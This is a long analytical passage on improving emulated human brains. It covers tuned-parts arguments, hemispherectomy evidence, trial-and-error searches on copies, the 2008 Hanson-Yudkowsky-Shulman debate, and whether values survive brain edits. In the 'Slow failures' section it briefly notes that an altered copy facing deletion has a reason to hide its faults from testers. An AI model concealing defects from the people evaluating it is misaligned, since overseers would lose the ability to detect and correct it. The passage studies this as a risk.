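
### Yudkowsky's argument about tuned parts

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued against upgrading human brains. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they were at the time, and natural selection could not adapt it in advance to neighbours of a different size or strength. Yudkowsky argued that although human ancestors gained a relatively larger frontal cortex, enlarging it further would push the other regions outside the range of conditions they evolved for, and the brain would start to malfunction. Each further change would take the brain further outside that range, so early successes would not guarantee later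 ones.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that shrinks the back of the cortex but spares the front. People who have it struggle with simple problems about shapes, yet many speak early and in complex sentences. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who suggests that signals from the front dominate the weakened signals from the back, so that a change in proportion alone alters how the whole brain works. But the fluency might instead come from practice, since a child who finds talking easier than most other things will do a lot of it.

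Yudkowsky also cites a test that Nick Bostrom proposed for mental enhancements. If an improvement had no drawbacks and a simple mutation could have produced it, one should ask why people don't have it already. For an emulation, there is often a good answer. The food supply and the size of the birth canal limited her ancestors' brains, but neither limits software, so she could have a larger brain. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because the rest of her brain would not be adapted to one enlarged region.

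That point applies more strongly to some changes than to others. Speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor keeps the parts matched to one another, though not to the outside world. Adding neurons everywhere in proportion disturbs the balance less than adding them in one place. If development ties the sizes of brain areas together, natural selection has had far more opportunity to act on brains that grew as a whole than on brains with one greatly enlarged area. An emulated engineer could enlarge a single area of her brain with a few commands, giving herself a kind of brain that has hardly ever undergone selection.

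Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could still improve a brain by changing one thing while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. So the more interdependent a brain's parts are, the more someone must understand before changing any of them.

### Living with half a brain

A hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe seizures, is a drastic test of how much brain parts depend on their neighbours. If each region could work only with the others unchanged, losing one hemisphere ought to ruin the other.

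Removing one hemisphere of a child's brain usually doesn't disrupt the rest. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. They found the usual networks in the remaining hemisphere, with more communication between networks than in other people. Ordinarily the left hemisphere matters most for recognising words and the right for faces. But Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* describes a study in which patients with only one hemisphere, whether left or right, averaged above 80 per cent on both tasks, though people with whole brains did better. In Pitt Med's *Overheard*, the researchers say this rules out hemispheres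 that come programmed for their jobs, because children without a left one might then never learn to read.

Patients permanently lose half of their field of vision, according to *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*, and fine movement on the side of the body opposite the surgery, according to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery*. In *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, Varadkar and Tisdall (2016) report on six children who had surgery on the left hemisphere between the ages of four and eight. Their understanding of speech returned to normal over three to eight years, but their grammar and their ability to repeat words remained weak.

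The operation probably makes brains look more tolerant of damage than they are. Surgeons remove a hemisphere that is already diseased, so the healthier one may have taken over much of its work beforehand, and the removal also rids the patient of seizures. Kliemann told Medical Xpress (*Brain scans reveal how the human brain compensates*, 2019) that a very small lesion can sometimes have devastating effects.

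This is good evidence against a strong version of Yudkowsky's argument, on which any large change to one part makes the rest fail, but it is not good evidence that the brain's parts are separable. If reading belonged to a module in the left hemisphere, patients who lost that hemisphere would have lost the ability to read. The patients did well because the brain has two broadly similar halves and the remaining one could learn, so their recovery shows redundancy and plasticity. These might help the engineer as much as separable parts would, since the rest of her brain could learn to adapt to an imperfect edit. That might take her years, although at a thousand times human speed eight years would take about three days of outside time. Her age would probably make recovery harder, but adults can recover too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning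 middle-aged man who had lost the use of a hemisphere after a stroke six years earlier. None of these cases involved improving a healthy brain, which is what the engineer would be trying to do.

### Shared regions and implants

Smaller injuries give the best evidence for separate parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists people who can no longer recognise faces, see colour or perceive motion, but whose minds otherwise work normally. Something in the brain must matter much more to those abilities than to others. But a selective loss doesn't prove that the damaged tissue had only one function. In Jonas and Kording's chip, disabling certain transistors stopped only one game from running, even though those transistors weren't specific to that game.

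Brain scans suggest that different tasks often share brain regions. The region once thought to handle only faces also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also plays a role in recognising actions, putting them in order and imagining movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Anderson argues that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in quite different kinds of tasks. If the engineer rebuilt Broca's area to make herself more eloquent, she might become worse at following a recipe. Activity in a region during a task doesn't prove that the task needs that region, so the overlap may be smaller than it looks, but she couldn't assume so in advance.

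Implants are more encouraging, because the brain's sensory areas give a device predictable places to connect. According to *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, when surgeons stimulate the primary sensory areas of epileptic patients, similar places produce similar sensations in different people. A cochlear implant sends electrical pulses to the auditory nerve when the inner ear has failed, and many deaf people learn to understand speech through it, even though the pulses are a crude substitute for the natural signal. The electrodes Smigrodzki mentioned do a similar job for signals leaving the brain.

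In both cases the brain learns to use a part it did not evolve with, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument. But both devices sit where signals enter or leave the brain, which is where Fodor's work and the network experiments give the most reason to expect separable parts. An implant that passes sound to the engineer's brain does not change how she weighs evidence or sets goals.

### Replacing, adding and redesigning

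If her brain is highly modular, the engineer can replace a part by recording every signal that goes in and out of it and building something that responds the same way. She can do this in a tangled brain too, but with many more signals to match. Modularity matters more when she wants the new part to be better, because an improved part must behave differently from the old one. In a modular brain, the change affects other parts through a few known connections, which she can adjust, but in a tangled one it reaches circuits she didn't know were involved, and she has to repair them or wait for them to adapt.

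Adding a part is easier than replacing one, since the old circuits can stay in place. Suppose an emulated person wants to multiply large numbers instantly. A conventional processor could do the arithmetic, but something would have to detect that she intended to multiply, turn the numbers into digits and return the answer in a form her neurons could use. If her brain were highly modular, there would be a clear place to make those connections. Otherwise, the answer could still appear before her simulated eyes, which is slower but requires no changes to the rest of her brain. This kind of addition looks feasible either way. A module that took over her planning would be harder to add, because it would have to connect to the reasoning that Fodor thought least modular.

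If her brain were highly modular, she could redesign the whole of it as Hora works, finishing and testing one region before going on to the next. With low modularity, she would have to change many regions together, with no stable stage at which to stop. Tyler makes a related argument in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, where he considers evolved brains unmaintainable because their hardware and software are "muddled together", with no natural split between a program and the machine that runs it. Some of the things she would most want to redesign may not be separate parts. The rule by which her synapses strengthen operates throughout the cortex, and if Smigrodzki is right that the cortex runs a fairly uniform algorithm, she could write a new rule once and apply it everywhere. That would make the rule simpler to write, but changing it would affect every region that learns by the old one, even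 if the regions were neatly separated.

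## Improvement by trial and error on copies

Natural selection produced the human brain by trial and error, and critics of the complexity premise think people could improve an emulated brain the same way, without understanding how it works. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon grants that the brain looks like "spaghetti code" and that nobody designed it for piecemeal improvement, but she argues that "if evolution can try variations, so can we".

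The engineer would first save a copy of herself, then start a second copy, change something in it, such as how quickly one kind of synapse weakens, and give it a week of ordinary work. If the altered copy works better than she does and seems otherwise unharmed, it becomes the starting point for the next change. If it is confused, miserable or just slower, she goes back to the saved version and tries something else. At a thousand times human speed, the week takes about ten minutes, and with enough hardware she could try a thousand changes in that time. She doesn't have to know why a change worked, as long as she can recognise a better engineer.

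Medicine has no equivalent to testing changes on copies of a brain. A patient who reacts badly to brain surgery can't be restored to their earlier state, and patients differ so much that a trial needs many of them to reveal a modest effect. The engineer's copies all start out identical. They will diverge even if she changes nothing, because brains are chaotic, so she would need several copies to test each change, but far fewer than the number of patients a drug trial needs. When she finds a version that works, the company can install it on all its hardware at once.

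### The 2008 debate

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman argued about how far this could go in a series of blog posts and comments in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company that had just produced the first clearly sane and cooperative emulation, which was very expensive to run.

Hanson thought the company's main task would then be to make the emulation cheaper. The first emulation would probably copy the brain in far more detail than it needed, so staff would try "multitudes of ways to cut corners" and check each time that the emulation stayed sane. He expected them to cut costs by several orders of magnitude quite easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. Later, a rich economy of emulations would also try reorganising their minds on a larger scale. The easy gains would again come first, and his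 experience of AI research led him to expect the rest to be very hard.

Most of these savings would leave the engineer's mind as it was. If her emulation stops tracking molecules that never affected her thinking, she has the same thoughts but costs less to run. So Hanson's optimism about costs is compatible with his later view that emulations allow only a limited set of tweaks.

Yudkowsky doubted that people could even make an emulation hundreds or thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it worked. He considered this a much stronger claim than saying that they could emulate a whole bird. He argued that anyone who could make a human emulation that much more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. He doubted that people could modify the brain much without superhuman intelligence, and he foresaw smart people who had seemed nice at first "all slowly going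 insane in the same way".

He moves too quickly from emulations that need less computing power to cleverer ones. A team that removes detail can check whether the simplified copy behaves as the original did. But to make an emulated engineer cleverer, the team has to decide what counts as better, and then look for damage in everything else she does.

Shulman expected the most. He described a government project that scans a few able and loyal people and sets millions of copies to work on improving emulations. The project could test copies "to destruction", examine their digital brains directly and regularly replace its workers with earlier saved versions. Those earlier versions would also check whether each modification had affected the workers' values. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts, gives a simple model of the feedback. Let s be the research that people and emulations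 have done on emulation design, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The outcome depends on how efficiency responds to research. If efficiency e rises in proportion to research s, so that e = ks, research doubles at regular intervals of ln 2 / (hk), and ten times as much hardware makes each doubling ten times as fast. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 40 per cent longer than the last. If e reaches a ceiling, research continues at a constant rate, without an explosion. Hanson's forecast in effect assumes that efficiency levels off early. Shulman thought that a jump from thousands of human researchers to many millions of emulated ones would produce large gains even with diminishing returns. Neither had any data on how efficiency responds to research,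 and nobody can have much until there is an emulation to improve.

### Algernon's Law

Natural selection has acted on brains for a very long time, so it may already have found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky (1996) stated this as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is a laboratory mouse in a story by Daniel Keyes; an operation raises the mouse's intelligence, which later collapses. Yudkowsky reasoned that the human brain expanded enormously in the recent past and is now at a local optimum, a design that any small change makes worse. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer, and its benefits outweighed its side effects, it would probably have occurred and spread by now.

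The law is a problem for blind search, because the changes that are easiest to stumble on are also the most likely to have already arisen as mutations. Yudkowsky wrote that the law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident", and compared it to Murphy's Law as something every engineer should know and try to get round.

He allowed for several ways around it. A person may be willing to accept the drawback, as when extra neurons for one ability leave fewer for others. Someone could also design a set of changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would take eons to assemble. And some traits benefit a person's genes more than they benefit her. Yudkowsky suspected that people get bored and burn out partly because ancestors who could always override temptation for the sake of their principles would have had fewer descendants. An emulation who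 does not care how many descendants she has could remove this limit. But the engineer who stopped caring about her sister after increasing her own absorption in work had made this kind of change.

The law also applies only to enhancements that are both simple and major. It gives much less reason to doubt that many small improvements exist, each too slight for natural selection to have spread quickly.

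### Asking why people did not evolve that way

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the full version of the test that Yudkowsky cites in his argument about tuned parts. The test is to explain why people don't already have a proposed improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation: the trade-offs have changed, evolution could not produce the trait, or people want something that evolution did not select for.

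An emulation changes the trade-offs more than any change of diet or medicine could. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. An emulation doesn't have to meet those energy needs or fit within a skull and birth canal, but twice as many neurons would need at least twice as much computing. In Hanson's scenario, competition drives wages down almost to the cost of running an emulation, so one with a larger brain would have to earn enough to cover the extra computing. The gain is also uncertain. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the original chapter, gives the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability as about 0.4, so size accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in ability between people.

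The demands on her brain have changed as well. Foragers had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while office workers have to concentrate on spreadsheets for hours. The engineer might therefore benefit from being less distractible, or from having some of the cortex that processes smells do mathematics instead.

The appendix illustrates how evolution can get stuck. People might have been better off without an appendix, which easily becomes infected, but a smaller one is more prone to infection than a larger one, so natural selection could not shrink it gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one go. Evolution can also be too slow. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it, which is about 230,000 years for humans. A company could give every emulation an equally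 beneficial change in an afternoon.

The last explanation applies whenever the engineer wants something other than descendants. Contraception passes the test on these grounds, since evolution wouldn't be expected to produce a way of having fewer descendants. In practice, though, the company might decide what counts as an improvement instead of the engineer, and repeated selection by employers could change what emulations value.

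Some attractive changes would fail in trials. Emulations would gain time by giving up sleep, and they wouldn't need it to save energy. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution about drugs that reduce it. A faithful scan would reproduce whatever in the brain depends on sleep, so an emulation that never slept might deteriorate just as a person would.

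Passing the test removes one reason to expect a hidden drawback, but the change may still fail, as Yudkowsky expected an enlarged frontal cortex would.

### An illustration: the best of 1,000 tweaks

Blind search has diminishing returns if the effects of random tweaks on the engineer's output follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 tweaks lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above it, and the best of a million lies 4.9 above it. After the first thousand tries, another 999,000 therefore add only 1.7 standard deviations on average. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real brain.

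Whether the best tweak improves her output depends on the average effect, which is probably negative, because most random changes to a working brain do harm. Suppose the average tweak lowers her output by 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 1,000 tweaks then raises it by about 1.5 per cent. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, even the best of 1,000 lowers it by almost 2 per cent.

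Errors in testing reduce the gain further. If luck affects the test results as much as the tweaks do, half the top-scoring tweak's lead will be due to luck. The tweak's true effect will be only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the engineer should retest the leading candidates before she adopts one.

Several rounds of tweaks help much more than one larger round. If each round of 1,000 tweaks adds 1.5 per cent, ten rounds add about 16 per cent, while a single round of 10,000 would add less than 3 per cent. This assumes that changes from earlier rounds still help after later ones, and that new improvements remain to be found. Both assumptions may be false for a brain whose parts depend closely on one another.

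### An illustration: one peak or ninety-three

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised the NK model in the 1980s to study how interactions between genes affect evolution. It is a second illustration, and again not a model of any real brain. A design has N traits, each of which is on or off. Each trait contributes a random amount to the total, and the amount depends on its own state and on the states of K other traits:

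F = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

A design is a peak if switching any single trait makes it worse. A search that changes one trait at a time and keeps only improvements stops at the first peak it reaches.

Ten traits with two settings each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, designs. If the traits act independently (K = 0), each has a better setting however the others are set, so there is only one peak and every uphill path leads to it. On average, a random starting design has five traits at the worse setting, so the search needs five improvements.

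If every trait depends on all the others (K = 9), switching one trait changes every contribution, and the new total is unrelated to the old. Biologists call this a house of cards. A design is a peak if it is better than its ten neighbours. Each of these eleven designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of a peak is 1 in 11, and there are about 1,024 / 11, or 93, peaks. As *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains, each step uphill roughly halves the number of better designs that remain, so a climb ends after only a few steps, often on a low peak.

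Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, also analyse designs whose traits fall into separate groups and interact only within their own group. The expected number of peaks in the whole landscape is then the product of the expected numbers for each group. A tester who knows which traits belong together can find the best setting for each group in turn, which saves a great deal of work.

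| How the ten traits interact | Expected peaks | Tests that guarantee the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 11 |
| In five pairs | about 4 | 16 |
| In two groups of five | about 28 | 63 |
| All with one another | about 93 | 1,024 |

With ten traits, the engineer could test all 1,024 designs, even in the case shown in the last row. With a hundred fully interdependent traits, there would be about 10³⁰ designs and 10²⁸ peaks, and testing every design at a trillion a second would take 40 billion years. Trial and error removes the need to understand a brain, but it works well only if the brain's parts are fairly independent. It is therefore a much better reply to the complexity premise than to the premise that no one can change the parts separately.

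The fitness landscapes of real organisms lie between the extremes. Hwang and colleagues report that measured landscapes are less rugged than the house of cards. Chemists and biologists often improve proteins by repeated mutation and selection, and *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* explains that steady selection works well where the effects of mutations add up and poorly where they interact. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) mentions a large laboratory experiment that found 514 peaks, only 74 of them high. None of these results comes from a brain, and nobody knows how rugged the landscape around a human brain would be.

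The engineer would have a great advantage over natural selection on a rugged fitness landscape, because she can keep an inferior copy running and alter it again, in the hope that a second change makes up for the first. A lineage that gets worse usually dies out before it can get better. She could look for the packages of compensating changes that Yudkowsky described, but the number of possible packages grows very quickly with their size. A thousand possible tweaks make 499,500 pairs. If she tests a thousand copies at a time for ten minutes each, testing every pair would take three and a half days, every set of three about three years, and every set of four nearly 800 years. To find a package of twenty changes, she would need some way to narrow the search.

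She could also start the search from scans of other people. The fitness peak a population reaches depends on its starting point and the order in which mutations occur, according to *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*. A company with thousands of scans could run the search from each one and keep the best result.

A search over existing settings would never amount to radical self-modification, however much it improved her. To modify herself radically, she would have to let the search alter things like the rule by which her synapses strengthen. Random changes of this kind would probably do more harm on average than random changes to settings. They would also be harder to judge, since a copy that had lost much of its ability to learn might still get through a week's work using what it already knew.

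### Slow failures

If altered emulations tend to go insane gradually, as Yudkowsky expected, testing a copy for a week of its own time won't reveal it. A copy running at a thousand times human speed could live through twenty years in about a week of outside time. But if the engineer and her colleagues also run at that speed, they will experience the test as a twenty-year wait. They can avoid this only by running more slowly than the copies. The copies would also need company at their own speed, because twenty years of isolation could drive even an unaltered person mad.

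Ruling out rare failures makes such tests expensive. A tweak might drive one copy in a thousand insane within twenty years. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, the company must run about 3,000 copies for twenty years without a single failure, or 60,000 years of experience for one tweak. It might accept a higher risk for a single worker, but not if it intended to replace a million workers with the new version.

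Some faults would appear only in untested circumstances or after a later change. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that health authorities have recommended drugs and diets based on large clinical trials and later found them harmful. A person's character is harder to measure than blood pressure. An altered copy who knows she will be deleted if the result is bad also has a reason to hide her symptoms. Shulman's proposal to examine the digital brain directly would help only if someone could read what it contained, which trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary.

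Saved copies limit the damage, but an engineer who restores one loses the memories she has formed since it was made. If a fault takes ten years to appear, she would forget everything she learned and everyone she met in those years. She therefore has more reason to live with a fault the longer it takes to appear.

### The discarded copies

Ten rounds of 1,000 tweaks would create 10,000 altered people, and the company would keep at most ten of them. If the average tweak is harmful, most would be worse off than the engineer, and some would suffer badly. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that Hanson had described a "completely unethical process" without saying so. He said an economist should at least mention when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson answered that it wasn't obviously wrong to experiment on a willing volunteer, or on oneself.

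Consent is more complicated here than in an ordinary medical trial. The engineer can agree beforehand that the company may delete any copy that fails, but the company would be deleting the altered copy, who may no longer agree. The company could instead pause failed copies and store them in case someone learns to repair them. That would avoid killing them, but it would not prevent any suffering during the test. The company could also try changes first on isolated pieces of emulated cortex or on emulated animals, but neither could show whether a person would stay sane.

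These objections might slow the search a great deal, and Salamon thinks that moral objections could prevent people from testing and restarting emulations in this way at all. But Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would have few scruples about discarding its own failed copies and could run searches that more careful projects refused to attempt.

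## Whether values survive changes to the brain

A company that searches for better versions of the engineer will judge them mostly by their work. Within a week it can tell whether an altered copy writes better software. The copy might also care less about her sister, and nobody would have tested for that. The company would have much less to worry about if the engineer's values sat in one part of her brain, which its staff could leave alone while altering the rest.

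### Values as a small file

Shulman's groups of self-sacrificing emulations would keep their values stable by regularly replacing working copies with fresh ones from the same saved state. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought Shulman was picturing a mind's values as a static file that stays small however large the mind is. To Hanson, it was "far from obvious" that values in large minds can be separated so easily from everything else. When the parts of a large system adapt separately to local circumstances, their values may change separately too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

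Genetic and cultural evolution have long been fitting people for loyal teams, so he also expected that making an emulation even more loyal would weaken something else, such as her mental agility. If her values were stored separately from her abilities, the company could change them without making her any slower.

Hanson's examples are mostly about groups. Members of a firm, for example, share values more than citizens of a nation do, but this is little evidence of how one brain stores its values. Shulman's own plan still suggests that Hanson is right about emulations, at least as long as nobody can read them. Restoring a saved copy of an emulation erases any change in its loyalties, but also any skills it has learned since the copy was made. If the company could find the emulation's values, it would restore only those and keep the skills.

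### Harder to improve, easier to spoil

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey describes two problems with AI that closely resembles a human brain. A very close copy may be hard to modify and upgrade extensively, so AI that is easier to change might outcompete it. Even if people could modify the copy easily, the messiness of human thought would make it hard to ensure that its values stayed good as it changed. Both problems have the same cause. If everything in a brain depends on everything else, a change meant to improve one ability is likely to fail, and if it works, it is also more likely to alter something else by accident.

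Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the danger to values with LIDA, an architecture in which small processes compete for attention. Some of these processes would detect morally relevant facts and form coalitions with others to bring those facts to the system's attention. The system behaves well only if the right coalition wins each time, which could be difficult or impossible to ensure after drastic changes.

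Suppose the engineer's mind works like this, and she is tempted to hide a fault from a customer to meet a deadline. The processes that discourage lying have a combined strength of 10, and those that favour meeting the deadline have a strength of 9, so she admits the fault. An upgrade then strengthens the deadline processes by 20 per cent, to 10.8, to make her better at meeting deadlines. Now she hides the fault, although nobody changed the processes that discourage lying. Staff could not keep her honest by leaving any one part of such a mind unchanged, because her honesty depends on the balance between parts.

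The interdependence of the brain's parts is a fragile reason to expect that emulations would keep roughly human values. Suppose, using invented figures, that each useful change has a 0.1 per cent chance of disturbing the owner's values if her brain is highly modular, and a 10 per cent chance if it is tangled. After a hundred changes, the owner of the modular brain still has a 90 per cent chance of having her old values. The owner of the tangled brain is down to 90 per cent after one change and 59 per cent after five. Interdependence therefore protects her values only if it stops nearly all changes. If it merely makes them rare, she may end up worse off than someone whose brain is easy to edit. She could go back to an earlier copy if she noticed the damage, but with changed values she may not see it as damage.

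Some designs for self-improving AI would deal with this by requiring a proof. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite furthers its goals. The proof requires a formal statement of the goals and a complete description of the machine. The engineer has no formal statement of her goals, and her files describe her brain but don't explain how it works. Even good proofs can mislead. Cryptographers have proved communication protocols secure, but attackers broke the working versions because the proofs relied on assumptions that were false in practice. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it might be impossible to prove that a change preserves a goal like respect for human values, though they would still try.

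### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes offers a more hopeful picture of the brain, in which the sources of human motivation are largely separate from the parts that learn. He describes it in *Two subsystems* (2026), part of a series of posts on brain-like AI that he first published in 2022 and has since revised. His "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its learning rules and large-scale wiring plan are innate, but it starts with no useful content, like an artificial neural network whose weights are still random.

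The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the rest. It contains many specific innate reactions, such as getting goosebumps in the cold or feeling afraid at the edge of a drop. It also sends signals that train the learning subsystem, above all a reward signal. Byrnes suggests that people and squirrels have vaguely similar learning algorithms in the cortex but learn to do different things, largely because the human brainstem rewards high status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

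He calls the sources of these rewards innate drives. They include hunger, curiosity and the social instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty. A goal such as getting out of debt instead comes from drives acting together with what a person has learned, because the steering subsystem contains no concept of debt.

If Byrnes is right, the engineer could add a lot of cortex without altering the circuits that make kindness or company rewarding to her. The parts she would have to leave unchanged would make up less than a tenth of her brain. She would not need to understand those circuits, as long as she kept their connections to everything else the same.

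But leaving her drives alone would not be enough to preserve her values. Her love for her sister depends on an innate ability to form attachments and on what her cortex has learned about her sister. If she replaced the rule by which her synapses strengthen, and the new rule scrambled what the old one had stored, she could still form attachments but might have to get to know her sister all over again. Byrnes's division is therefore more helpful for adding capacity than for redesigning how she learns.

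It also makes her drives easier to find for anyone who wants to change them. If motivation comes from a small set of circuits, a company might one day replace them with others it prefers, which nobody could do if motivation were spread through the whole brain. Byrnes expects builders of brain-inspired AI to choose non-human drives unless someone persuades them not to.

### The evidence for two systems

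Some of the evidence comes from newborns, because if the cortex starts out without useful content, other parts of the brain must produce any useful behaviour they are born with. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), another post in the series, cites Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Byrnes warns that such research is easy to misread. Scientists have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old baby has also had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

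The cortex also looks fairly uniform, although it does very different things, from vision to language to planning. That would make sense if each area ran a similar learning algorithm on different inputs. The number of layers varies from three to six or more, but Byrnes points out that the types blend gradually into one another, which would be surprising if they ran unrelated algorithms. He feels strongly that the cortex is basically uniform but acknowledges that opinions differ.

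The evidence that drives come from the steering subsystem is partly experimental. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) reports that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes fully expects the same of humans. He also draws a comparison with MuZero, a program that learns to play games by maximising a reward. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves for ever, and it would not start fighting for justice. He concludes that even people's higher desires must come, directly or indirectly, from some innate reward.

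The rodent results show that these cells matter a great deal to certain behaviours, though other things may matter too. The argument from MuZero supports the view that a learner needs some source of motivation, but it doesn't show that a few innate circuits determine most of what an adult values. For example, two sisters with similar drives can grow up to care about very different causes.

The engineer most needs to know whether drives and intelligence can vary separately. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but understand the world well. His evidence includes a couple of people he has known, so it is suggestive at best. He also compares species by the size of the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the learning parts of the brain. It takes up 22 per cent of the brain's volume in frogs, 51 per cent in chickens, 79 per cent in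 chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans. Evolution has therefore greatly enlarged the learning parts without leaving animals unable to feel hunger or care for their young. However, the steering parts also became more elaborate over the same period, and selection had millions of generations to adjust one to the other, far more time than the engineer would take.

Even the steering subsystem changes with experience. In mice, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes animals more aggressive after repeated wins in fights. In rats, another circuit increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Such adjustments involve few settings, perhaps only one, so they would be much easier to monitor than the contents of the cortex. But an engineer could still alter her drives without modifying the circuits, by changing the experiences that feed into them.

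Many specialists reject this view. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the mind has many innate modules, and Byrnes expects most of these psychologists to strongly disagree that the cortex learns from scratch. He lists computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly among those who agree with him, and isn't sure whether his view counts as mainstream. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a "remarkable synthesis", but its author already held a partly similar view, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. If the critics are right, some innate motivation may be spread through the cortex, among the parts the engineer would most like to upgrade.

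### Drugs, dementia and electrodes

Doctors already give treatments that act on the brain and sometimes change what patients want. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. In DOMINION, the largest study of the side effects, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues checked 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and for binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of patients on an agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others.

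DOMINION examined each patient only once and did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between patients could explain some of the result. Younger patients, for example, are more likely both to receive agonists and to have these problems. But people who take the same drugs for restless legs can develop these problems too, and the behaviour often fades when doctors reduce the dose, so the drugs probably cause much of the difference.

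It is less clear that the drugs change what patients ultimately care about. A man who gambles away his savings may be horrified and want to stop. His basic values could be intact while his control over his behaviour has weakened. Other patients hide the gambling or see nothing wrong with it, which looks more like a change of values. In either case, a simple chemical change can change the course of someone's life without making them noticeably less intelligent.

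The study is also relevant to Byrnes's division. The dopamine cells involved lie in the midbrain, part of the brainstem, and send many of their signals to the striatum, which he assigns to the learning subsystem. An agonist acts on the cells that receive these signals. The engineer could therefore develop a passion for roulette without changing any of her drive circuits, if she changed how the rest of her brain responds to them.

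Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages the frontal and temporal lobes of the cortex. People who have it often become callous, impulsive or indifferent to others while their memory is still fairly good. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with this disease, Alzheimer's, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly impairs movement. They asked how the patient had changed and whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Perceived identity changed most in frontotemporal dementia and least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Changes in moral character explained the differences best, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

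This survey recorded relatives' opinions, some of them from people who were exhausted and grieving, and did not measure the patients' values directly. But it suggests that an emulation could pass every test of memory and skill and still seem like somebody else to her family. Since the damage is mostly to the cortex, the survey also confirms that intact innate drives cannot preserve a person's moral character without the learned part.

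Deep brain stimulation is the closest thing in medicine to tweaking a brain. Surgeons implant electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's, and doctors can then turn the current up or down. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient whose stimulator let him move well but made him manic, and he spent recklessly and ran up serious debts. With different settings he recovered his judgment but became bedridden. His doctors asked him to decide while his judgment was clearer, and he chose the stimulation that let him move, knowing he would have to live on a psychiatric ward.

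His mania after that decision would not count as value drift, since he had accepted it beforehand in order to be able to move. An emulation might make a similar choice for the sake of her career, and a rule that forbids only changes she would reject would not stop her.

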